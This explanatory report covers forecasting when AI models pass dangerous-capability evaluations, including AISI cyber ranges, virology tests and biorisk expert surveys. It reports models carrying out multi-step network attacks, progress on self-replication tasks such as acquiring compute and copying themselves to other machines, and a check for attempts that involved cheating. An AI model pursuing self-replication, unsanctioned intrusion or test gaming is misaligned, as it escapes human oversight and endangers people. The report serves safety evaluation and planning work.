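The table below lists when a model first reached each standard and the repeat results on The Last Ones. Most of the early results don't name the model because the UK AI Security Institute's trends report omits names. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists in April 2025, belongs in the same record.

| Date | Test | Standard | Model and result | Source |
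|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AISI biology questions | Expert score of 38% | Not named | UK AI Security Institute |
| Mid-2024 | AISI laboratory troubleshooting | Expert scores of 44% (biology) and 38% (chemistry) | Not named | UK AI Security Institute |
| Late 2024 | AISI laboratory protocols | A feasible procedure, with no essential part missing | Not named | UK AI Security Institute |
| 2025, in April or later | AISI expert-level cyber tasks | Solving any task that typically requires 10 years of experience | Not named | UK AI Security Institute; AISI |
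| Mid-2025 | AISI troubleshooting with images | Expert scores of 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets | Not named | UK AI Security Institute |
| Early 2023 to summer 2025 | Components of self-replication, 11 tasks | No expert baseline | Best result rose from under 5% to over 60% | UK AI Security Institute |
| By December 2025 | ABC-Bench | Median expert | Models that don't refuse | Cai |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Completing all 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | AISI |
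| April 30, 2026 | The Last Ones | Completing all 32 steps | GPT-5.5, 2 of 10 | The Decoder |
| May 13, 2026 | The Last Ones | Completing all 32 steps | GPT-5.5, 3 of 10; newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, 6 of 10 | AISI |
| May 13, 2026 | Cooling Tower | Completing the range | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, 3 of 10 | AISI |
| December 1, 2026 | Zero Energy | Administrative control of the research network | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | AISI; Mathur |

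Only four rows are strict crossings, where a model equaled or beat a score that human experts had achieved: the biology questions, the two kinds of troubleshooting and ABC-Bench. The expert-level cyber tasks are called that because of the experience they usually require, and solving one is much easier than matching an expert across the whole set. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long an expert would need. Completing the range shows that a model can carry out the attack, but not that it is as reliable as a person.

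Because the self-replication figure is an average, it doesn't show that by the third quarter of 2025 the best models did well at getting money and computing power but worse at copying themselves onto other machines and staying there.

The dates mark different events. Those from the trends report are models' first release dates, but AISI sometimes tested a later checkpoint of a model released before 2025, so a few of those crossings may have happened later than the dates suggest. The 2026 dates are when the results came out, and the models may have had the ability earlier. For example, OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level three months before the Zero Energy result appeared.

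### Checking a reported crossing

If a model passes despite a small token budget or basic agent software, the crossing is still valid. Such limits matter when an evaluator reports that a model has not passed. The first things to check in a reported crossing are errors that raise scores.

- Does the model still pass if every attempt that involved cheating counts as a failure? This requires someone to have read the transcripts.
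- Could the model have seen the questions in training, or found the answers online during the test?
- Did any fault in the set-up help it? If so, the result holds only for the easier version of the task.
- Did human experts take the same version of the test, or is the baseline an estimate of how they would do?
- How many attempts did the model get? One genuine success shows that it can do a task, but a claim about how often it succeeds needs many more than ten attempts.
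- Which checkpoint did the evaluator test, and does the date refer to the model's release, the test or the publication of the result?
- If the report is that a model did not pass, were its safety filters off, and had its score stopped rising by the time the tokens ran out?

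## Extrapolating from past results

A forecaster can use past test results to estimate when models will reach a baseline. If the test gives a percentage score, the forecaster projects the best score forward. If it has tasks of many lengths, the forecaster projects the time horizon. Both methods assume progress will continue at its past rate. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, that assumption gave dates that were much too late.

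### Tests scored from 0 to 100 percent

Scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve over time. They rise slowly while most questions are too hard for any model, then quickly, then slowly again when only the hardest questions remain. A straight line through the early scores therefore gives a date for models matching experts that is too late. A line through the steep middle can give a date that is too early if the experts scored near the top, and it eventually predicts scores above 100 percent.

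Log-odds avoid much of this problem. The odds of a correct answer are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 80 percent means odds of 4. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns the most common kind of S-shaped curve into a straight line. The method has four steps:

1. List each date on which a model set a new record on the test, with its score.
2. Convert each score *p*, written as a fraction, to log-odds: ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).
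3. Fit a straight line to the log-odds over time.
4. Convert the expert baseline in the same way, and find the date when the line reaches it.

In this hypothetical example, the experts scored 60 percent.

| Date | Best score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | 0.087 | −2.44 |
| July 2025 | 14% | 0.163 | −1.82 |
| January 2026 | 23% | 0.299 | −1.21 |
| Expert baseline | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |

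The fitted line rises by about 0.103 a month and stands at −1.82 in July 2025. At that rate, it needs about 22 months to rise the remaining 2.23, so models should match the experts around May 2027. A straight line through the raw percentages rises by 1.25 points a month and reaches 60 percent in July 2028, more than a year later.

The method doesn't work until a model gets something right, because the log-odds of zero are undefined. Forecasters therefore can't yet fit a line for FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, which no model in Irregular's comparison solved. If guessing alone earns 25 percent, or faulty answer keys cap scores at 95 percent, the forecaster should first rescale the scores to the possible range.

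Two or three results are rarely enough for a reliable forecast. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent in October 2024 and o3 scored 43.8 percent in April 2025. A straight line through the log-odds of those two scores predicts about 65 percent for April 2026, but GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent that month. The same line reaches 75 percent in November 2026. Refitting the line to all three scores moves that date to about April 2028.

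A deeper objection to reading such lines as the speed of progress is that, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, AI has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which each step means the same amount of improvement. A higher score is evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Changing the scale can also change which gains look larger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but the odds of success grew by a factor of 2.9 on the shorter tasks and 3.6 on the longer ones.

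This matters less for a crossing date, because the forecaster only has to predict a score. A steady past rise in the log-odds is enough for that, whether or not each step represents an equal gain in ability.

### Tests with tasks of different lengths

Percentage scores also rarely show a long-term trend, because a single test doesn't last long enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master a test soon after it appears, and that scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Task length puts tests of very different difficulty on a common scale.

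Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on each task and then ran the models on the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's 50 percent time horizon. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to around 30 hours, so one chart could cover six years of models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

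METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a shorter account of the work, suggests why length is a good measure of difficulty. Models seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from a mistake has a 50 percent chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, it has the same chance of finishing about 138 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish half the time, so if errors kept halving at a regular pace, task length could grow exponentially.

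To make a forecast, the researcher fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models and reads off the doubling time. The time until models reach a target length is then:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

For example, going from a one-hour to an eight-hour horizon takes three doublings, or 15 months if each takes five months. Both horizons must be measured at the same success rate. In the simple model above, the 80 percent horizon is about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, so mixing the two would make the forecast wrong by more than one doubling time.

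### The AISI cyber forecast

The formula can be applied to a dangerous-capability test using AISI's cyber results. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, under AISI's usual token limit, would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours. AISI published two doubling times but no forecast of when a model would reach that length, so the dates below are calculated from its figures.

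Twelve hours is 720 minutes, or 45 times the model's horizon, which is about 5.5 doublings (log₂(45) ≈ 5.5). The count starts at the end of September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Doubling time | Calculation | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's November 2025 estimate) | 5.5 × 8 = 44 months | May 2029 |
| 4.7 months (AISI's February 2026 estimate) | 5.5 × 4.7 = 26 months | November 2027 |

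By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 also solved five of the six on every attempt, and it solved the sixth after AISI removed the token cap. The date forecast from the February estimate was about a year and a half too late, and the date forecast from the November estimate was three years too late.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been a poor starting point, though. AISI used it to illustrate how to read a horizon, and its post doesn't give the best model's horizon in November or February. Stronger models had come out by February. AISI's study of token budgets gives the best recent models a horizon of roughly two hours under the same cap. If the best model in February had a two-hour horizon, the target was 2.6 doublings away, and the forecast would have been February 2027, still about nine months late. At a doubling time of 4.7 months,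 the forecast would have correctly been May 2026 only if the best model had a horizon of almost eight hours in February.

Completing the six longest tasks is strong evidence that a model has a long horizon, but it doesn't establish that the horizon is exactly 12 hours. A model's horizon depends on its results on all the tasks, and models sometimes fail tasks that people can do quickly.

### Sources of error in AISI's estimates

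Six long tasks is a small sample. A model that could do only 80 percent of all possible tasks of that length would still have about a one-in-four chance (0.8 to the sixth power) of being able to do all six that AISI happened to choose. A larger set might include long tasks that models find much harder or easier.

The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few timed attempts at the six longest tasks. The forecast wouldn't change if every time were double its true value, because the ratio between the target and the current horizon would stay the same. But if only the 12-hour figure were double its true value, the forecast would move earlier by one doubling time.

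AISI also had few models to fit the curve to. To check whether the result depended on any one of them, it left each out in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Starting from Claude Sonnet 4.5, that range gives dates from August 2027 to January 2028, all well after Mythos Preview's result. The check shows that no single model determined the past trend, but it does not show whether the next model will follow it.

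The change from 8 to 4.7 months may not be entirely an acceleration either, although the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) regards it as a speed-up. AISI's trends report describes eight months as an upper bound, and the two figures cover different periods. The report's chart starts in early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared.

### Doubling times on other tests

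Other researchers have found similar doubling times in cybersecurity. Peters (2025), in *extending cyber task horizons*, combined five public tests and estimated a doubling time of about five months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

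The horizons are much less consistent. Peters put the best models' 50 percent horizon at six minutes in June 2025, while the UK AI Security Institute put it at over an hour by the middle of that year. The tests differ in their tasks, time estimates and number of attempts. A forecaster can reasonably use a doubling time from another test as a cross-check, but the current horizon and the target should come from the same test.

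METR's series on software tasks is the longest and shows the clearest change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's original estimate as a doubling every seven months. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, the post put growth at about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of 3.6 months and puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week.

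| Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Software | Before 2024 | About 7.6 months (3 times a year) | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Software | Pace reported in early 2026 | About 3.6 months (10 times a year) | *METR Time Horizons* |
| Software, 80% success | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview | AISI's fit to METR's data |
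| Software | Pace reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | Faisal |
| Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months | The Decoder |
| Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months | The Decoder |
| Cyber, 80% success | Since late 2024, before Mythos Preview | 4.7 months | AISI |

The choice of period matters more than the choice between software and cyber tasks. For a target three doublings away, the slowest figure in the table gives 29 months and the fastest gives 11.

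### When extrapolation fails

A new training method can change the doubling time. The faster pace since 2024 coincides with heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, typically in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can check them. A line fitted only to earlier models would have predicted slower progress.

Some of this gain may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets. A developer can raise that share thirtyfold, from 1 to 30 percent, but can then only about triple it again without a larger total budget. The November doubling time doesn't show a slowdown yet.

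*Think Fast* (2026) offers indirect evidence of how much the newer methods contributed. It measured models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, and found that their horizons doubled about once a year. The estimated doubling time was 319 days (interval 155 to 612) when longer tasks with several rounds of action were included. The comparison with METR's results is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that written reasoning accounts for much of the speed of recent progress.

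The pace could also keep changing if AI models help build their successors. A METR investigation found that scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports three caveats: the score index covers easily checked tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version.

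A fixed doubling time can't represent this kind of acceleration. If the first doubling takes 4.7 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, 5.5 doublings take about 21 months instead of 26. The difference is modest over two years but grows quickly for more distant targets.

### The argument over abrupt abilities

Some researchers believe that models gain certain abilities suddenly, so that a record of failures gives little warning of the first success. Others think much of the suddenness comes from how tests are scored. The Last Ones, AISI's cyber range, for example, has 32 steps. If a model had to get each step right on the first try, it would finish about 3 percent of the time with a 90 percent success rate per step. At 95 percent it would finish 19 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 72 percent. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would see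 the ability appear almost suddenly, although the underlying skill had improved smoothly.

The results on that range fit the second view fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing half the steps on average when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish them all.

Zero Energy, AISI's harder range, is more difficult to explain this way, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on it and the Astra models succeeded every time. Help Net Security reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It may have come from many gradual improvements, but a forecaster with only the earlier scores would have had little reason to expect it.

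The practical problem remains even if the scoring argument is right. An attacker gains much more from a complete attack than from two-thirds of one, so a jump in completed attacks matters even if the underlying progress is gradual. The best response is probably to forecast partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, and then work out what it implies for complete success.

### Results near a test's ceiling

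Extrapolation also becomes unreliable when the best models approach the top of a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example from METR's software tasks. In January 2026, the longest measured 50 percent horizon was about five hours, and the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

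The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. The result was compatible with both almost no improvement over the previous model and a huge jump, so it could not show whether the trend had changed.

AISI's tasks also aren't long enough to show where the success of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would begin to fall. A doubling time calculated from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon and a 12-hour horizon in spring 2026 would be about six weeks, but close to meaningless, because it depends on two models and one of them is at the limit of the test.

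### Are smooth trends still the best guide?

The main argument for using them is that averaging over many tasks evens out the jumps on individual ones. AISI found rapid growth whichever models and methods it used, and METR's independent data showed a similar result. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, as calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

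Witkin disagrees, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and the human sample is small and biased. Software scores every task, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and none involves other agents. AISI's cyber tasks share some of these features. They are self-contained, but a real attacker may face defenders who notice a failed attempt and respond.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that projections from METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. OpenAI's figures support him. In October 2026, its agents succeeded on slightly less than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks, which implies a 50 percent horizon of a few hours. That is about a tenth of the work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. METR found a related weakness on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue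 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful.

These criticisms apply most strongly to claims about real-world work. They apply less to forecasts of when a model will pass a particular test, because the test has the same artificial features as the tasks behind the trend. Recent forecasts of cyber test results have erred in the other direction, with models reaching a given level earlier than the trend implied.

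The 2026 cyber results are evidence that abilities are growing rapidly, but also evidence against relying on any one doubling time. It isn't clear that they show a new, faster trend. In May, AISI left open whether the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results were a one-time jump. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, although that test was also near the highest level it could measure, so a larger jump might not have shown up.

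The Jakarta Post reports that by December AISI saw "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". The Zero Energy result makes another jump more plausible, but results from one range can't give a doubling time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that the public models' general test scores can defensibly be read as a single jump at Mythos, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Forecasters who see only public results may therefore recognize an acceleration late.

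Gains were also uneven within cybersecurity. Irregular's results on FrontierCyber imply that the odds of success on the easy challenges rose about tenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On the medium challenges, the success rate rose from 15 to 30 percent, an increase of only about 2.4 times in the odds. A single forecast for "cyber capability" would have been wrong for at least one of the two groups of challenges.

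A smooth trend is still a better starting point than intuition about the latest model, as long as the forecaster treats it as one estimate among several. It makes sense to calculate one date from the full history and another from the period since the last major change in training, and to allow for models matching experts before either date. A developer deciding when to have safeguards ready should plan around the early end of the range, because the 2026 models passed AISI's longest tasks sooner than even the fastest published estimate implied.

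For risks from people who can download a model and remove its safeguards, the forecaster also has to add the time open-weight models take to catch up with the leading ones. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used a lag of four to six months to predict that open models with abilities similar to Astra's would probably arrive during 2027, Help Net Security reports. That forecast assumes the lag will stay the same even as the leading models improve faster.

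## Asking experts and forecasters for dates

Forecasters need past results to draw a trend line, but they often have to give a date without them, as with FrontierCyber's unsolved Elite challenges. A new test has no past results until someone runs older models on it. Consequences are even harder to forecast. A forecaster can use the trend in test scores to estimate when models will match virologists, but no series of past events shows how the chance of an epidemic would change afterward.

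In these cases, forecasters have to rely on judgment, usually by surveying people. Some are specialists in the subject, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Judgment matters even when there is a good trend line, because someone has to decide whether the trend will continue.

### Designing the questions

Each question needs a rule for deciding whether the event happened. *AI and Biological Risk*, a blog post, predicts that models will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026. Its author admits that it is hard to say how much help would count as "significant support", so nobody could score this forecast with confidence. Naming a test and a baseline solves most of the problem. The rule should still cover awkward cases, such as a tie, or a model released in December whose score isn't published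 until January.

Respondents should also see the best current score, the experts' score and the dates of earlier records. Otherwise, they have to guess how good models are now before they can guess how fast models will improve. But seeing the same numbers may push everyone toward similar answers. An organizer can avoid this by asking for a date, then showing the scores and asking again.

A full distribution is much more useful than a single date. Suppose a virologist sees a 10 percent chance that models will match the experts by the end of 2026, a 50 percent chance by 2030 and a 90 percent chance by 2045. A developer that will accept at most a 10 percent chance of being late needs its safeguards ready by the end of 2026. If the virologist had answered only "2030", the developer might have planned for a date four years later.

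When respondents disagree widely, the group's forecast also depends heavily on which average is used. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. If five people answer 0.005, 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent, their median is 0.3 percent and their mean is about 2.3 percent.

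In a conditional question, respondents estimate how likely one event is if another happens first, such as the chance of a large epidemic in 2028 if a model matches top virologists by early 2026. The answer can be useful even if the respondent is wrong about when models will reach that level. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the model's skill in virology. A respondent who expected the match in 2032 but must assume it happens by early 2026 may conclude that AI in general is advancing faster than they thought, and raise their estimate of the risk for that reason too.

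Organizers should report the forecasts of subject experts and superforecasters separately, because the two groups often disagree even after talking to each other, and a single median would hide the disagreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament with 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They made forecasts alone, revised them after discussion within their own group, and revised them again after debating the other group. The two groups still disagreed substantially.

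Neither experts nor forecasters are always more reliable. Parry and colleagues found that superforecasters' predictions came closest to the result of a laboratory trial with novices. Virologists' predictions were furthest off, but the study included only 17 virologists.

### The 2025 survey on biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey that people cite most often as evidence that experts expect AI abilities to arrive later than they do. According to TIME, respondents answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and the results came out that July.

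The survey's participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the organization behind the survey. The experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

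These 46 were about 3% of the roughly 1,500 experts the organizers invited. The low response is understandable, since the invitation warned that the survey could take 5 to 15 hours. But people willing to spend that long on the subject may be more worried about it than their colleagues.

The survey described 13 scenarios, each a level of ability that a language model might reach. Respondents estimated when models would reach each level and how that would change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In one scenario, a model had to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a much higher bar than the average virologist's score of 22.1 percent.

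Most experts thought models would probably reach the abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040. For the VCT scenario, the median respondent gave a date after 2030.

The institute and SecureBio then compared models with a top team and found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the team in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute also thought models had probably reached a second ability in the survey, strong performance on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

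Forecasters predicted when a model would outperform the top team, but the institute reported that o3 matched it, so o3 might not have counted under a strict rule. The difference matters little for a forecast of 2030 or later, because the best VCT scores rose by another eight points over the following year.

### Wrong about the present or about the future?

Many people take the result to mean that experts underestimate how fast AI is improving. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that even specialists "consistently underestimate the pace of AI progress in their own fields". *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a forum post announcing the study, also says the respondents significantly underestimated AI progress.

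But a forecast can be too late even if the forecaster is right about the pace. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, took the survey in January 2025 and predicted that models would match the top team in January 2031. In this example, the team scored 43.8 percent, the same as o3. Ana and Ben could have used the log-odds method for projecting scores and still reached that date in very different ways.

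| | Best current score, in their view | Expected rise in log-odds per month | Predicted match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.06 | January 2031 |
| Ben | 33.6% | 0.006 | January 2031 |

Ana thinks models do about as well as random guessing, but she is nearly right about how fast they are improving. Justen found that the top score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold between models released in November 2022 and April 2025. If o3 scored about as well on those questions as on the whole test, that is a rise of at least 0.06 a month. Ben knows that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent in October 2024, but he expects progress to nearly stop. Showing Ana the current scores would correct her forecast, but Ben has already seen them, so he would have to change his mind about future progress.

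The real respondents were probably more like Ana. When they answered, SecureBio hadn't published any VCT results, and TIME reports that they didn't know SecureBio was testing models for this ability. By then, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had outscored about three-quarters of the virologists who took the test. Someone who knew this would have seen that models needed much less improvement.

Respondents probably didn't know how well a top team would do, either, because Williams and colleagues ran the comparison with a top team in response to the survey's findings. A respondent who expected a top team to get 90 percent could have given a late date even if they were right about current models and the pace of progress.

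A rough calculation suggests how much the scores would have helped. If Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 22 percent in February 2024, close to the average virologist's score, then the log-odds of the best score rose by about 0.07 a month until October, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6 percent. Extending that trend gives 43.8 percent in April 2025, the month of o3's result.

The exact agreement is partly luck, and the top team may have scored a little lower than o3. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact pace. A date after 2030 would have been hard to defend with the scores available at the time, because progress would have had to slow to about a tenth of its earlier rate to take until 2030 to reach 43.8 percent.

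The missing scores only partly excuse the respondents. Justen found models matching or beating experts on other biology tests, some of which had been public for months before the survey. A respondent who followed those tests had some reason to expect good results in virology too, though not a conclusive one, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be bad at working out why an experiment failed.

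The survey is much weaker evidence of whether these people can forecast progress over several years. Only about two months passed between the end of the survey and o3's result, and most of the improvement the respondents missed had happened before they answered. A fair test would start from accurate current scores and run long enough for progress to turn out faster or slower than they expected.

The early results could also show only that forecasts were too late. If models had already reached an ability by April 2025, a forecast of 2030 was too late, but a forecast of 2030 can't be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed. Models had reached one of the 13 abilities and probably a second. The dates for the other 11 could still turn out too early, too late or about right, so it is premature to say that the experts "consistently" underestimated progress. The institute worded its own heading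 more carefully, referring to experts underestimating *current* abilities.

The question also fell partly outside the experts' "own fields", because answering it well required knowing both how hard the VCT is for virologists and how quickly language models improve. The institute chose the experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, and the superforecasters for their general forecasting record. Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, but neither group was made up of specialists in measuring AI progress.

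If forecast dates are too late mainly because respondents don't know how well current models score, evaluators can remedy this fairly easily by giving them up-to-date scores, in confidence if necessary. If respondents still give dates that are too late after seeing the scores, anyone using their forecasts should plan for earlier dates than the median. The survey strongly supports sharing scores, but provides little evidence on whether planning for earlier dates is also needed.

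### What the risk figures refer to

The survey's risk estimates are better known than its dates. They give the probability that a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would occur in 2028. The table shows medians. The experts' figures for the first four rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the remaining figures come from *AI and Biological Risk*, which cites the full study.

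| Scenario | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% | 0.38% |
| AI matches the top virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% | — |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% | — |
| AI gives non-experts strong help at three stages of an attack, including 10% succeeding at influenza synthesis | 2.3% | 3% |

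The experts' estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent with safeguards, in a scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus with AI help. A model that does well on the VCT hasn't necessarily made that scenario real. TIME's account moves from the 1.5 percent figure to the 0.4 percent figure without mentioning the influenza scenario, so readers can easily mistake 0.4 percent for what would remain of the 1.5 percent after safeguards.

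The reduction also required several measures at once. Companies would have to protect their models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the models' safeguards, and the law would have to require makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The leading models would also have to be proprietary, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections. The last condition is hard to meet now that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scores more than twice as high as experts on the text-only questions in the revised VCT.

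In the VCT scenario, the experts' estimate rose fivefold, while the superforecasters' nearly doubled. The institute describes the two groups' results as similar, which is fair for the survey as a whole but not for this scenario. TIME's headline, that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely, reflects only the experts' estimate.

It is also unclear whether people raise their estimates when the assumed event actually happens. Parry and colleagues began their survey in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the top team. They asked about the same kind of outbreak in the same year, and the median estimate was again 0.3 percent. If those respondents had known about o3's result and reacted as the earlier experts said they would, the median should have been closer to 1.5 percent.

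This comparison is only suggestive, because the two surveys had different respondents and some people in the later one may not have heard about o3's result. Asking the original experts again would be a better check, and TIME reported that the institute planned to do so.

The outcome in 2028 will be almost no help in judging which risk estimate was right. The chance of no such epidemic that year is 99.7 percent if the true risk is 0.3 percent, and 98.5 percent if it is 1.5 percent. The estimates are best read as a record of how worried informed people were and which abilities and safeguards they thought would matter most.

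### Asking AI models instead

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* that AI models are bad at forecasting dates, so they may be a poor substitute for expert surveys, even though surveys are slow. Their test uses 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026, in eight fields. They asked six models about advances made after the models' training data ended.

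When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, the models did about as well as a coin toss. The best got 52.6 percent right, while always answering "no" would have scored 57 percent. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, by an average of 5 months for the best model and 36 for the worst. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted that a finding about opioid drugs would appear in November 2029, when the correct answer was December 2025. Letting models search for information from before their cutoff improved the forecasts but didn't fix these problems.

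The forecasts may look too late partly because the date questions cover only advances that had already happened by March 2026. A forecaster who was right on average about all possible advances would still look too late on the ones that arrived early. But this can't explain why the models did no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions.

The models were much better at predicting how an advance would come about than when. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from four options 79 percent of the time. A survey organizer could therefore use a model to suggest scenarios that the experts might overlook, and still ask people for the dates. Models released since the study may predict dates better, but a developer should check them on questions with known answers before relying on them.

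## How earlier forecasts turned out

The virology survey couldn't show whether forecasters misjudge how fast AI will improve, because its respondents hadn't seen the current scores. Other groups made forecasts knowing the current scores, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against results. They sometimes overestimated progress but more often underestimated it.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a date forecast is the gap between its median and the date of the event, but whether a gap is large depends on the rest of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that models will match the experts by the end of 2026, and a 50 percent chance by the end of 2030. If models match them at the end of 2028, the event comes two years before the median, at about the 30th percentile. For a good forecaster, events should come at least that early about three times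 in ten. If most events fall in the first tenth of the distribution, the forecasts underestimate the pace of progress.

Forecasters often grade yes-or-no predictions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 and a 65 percent forecast scores about 0.12. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

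A check of past forecasts should also include events that haven't happened yet. If 100 forecasts like the one above were perfectly calibrated, about ten of the events would happen by the end of 2026, each at least four years before its median. Anyone who scored only those ten would conclude that forecasters always expect events far too late. A fairer check is to add up the probabilities that forecasters gave for each of the 100 events happening by then, and compare the total with the number that did happen. In this example, both would be about ten.

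Questions with a fixed deadline, such as the best score on a test on December 31, all come due whether progress is fast or slow, so none has to be left out of the scoring. Some long-range predictions will still be unsettled when they are scored, but a scorecard can list them. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades the major predictions of an essay that expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027, and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. Leaving out the four unsettled predictions would raise the share on track from three out of eight to three out of four.

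### The record

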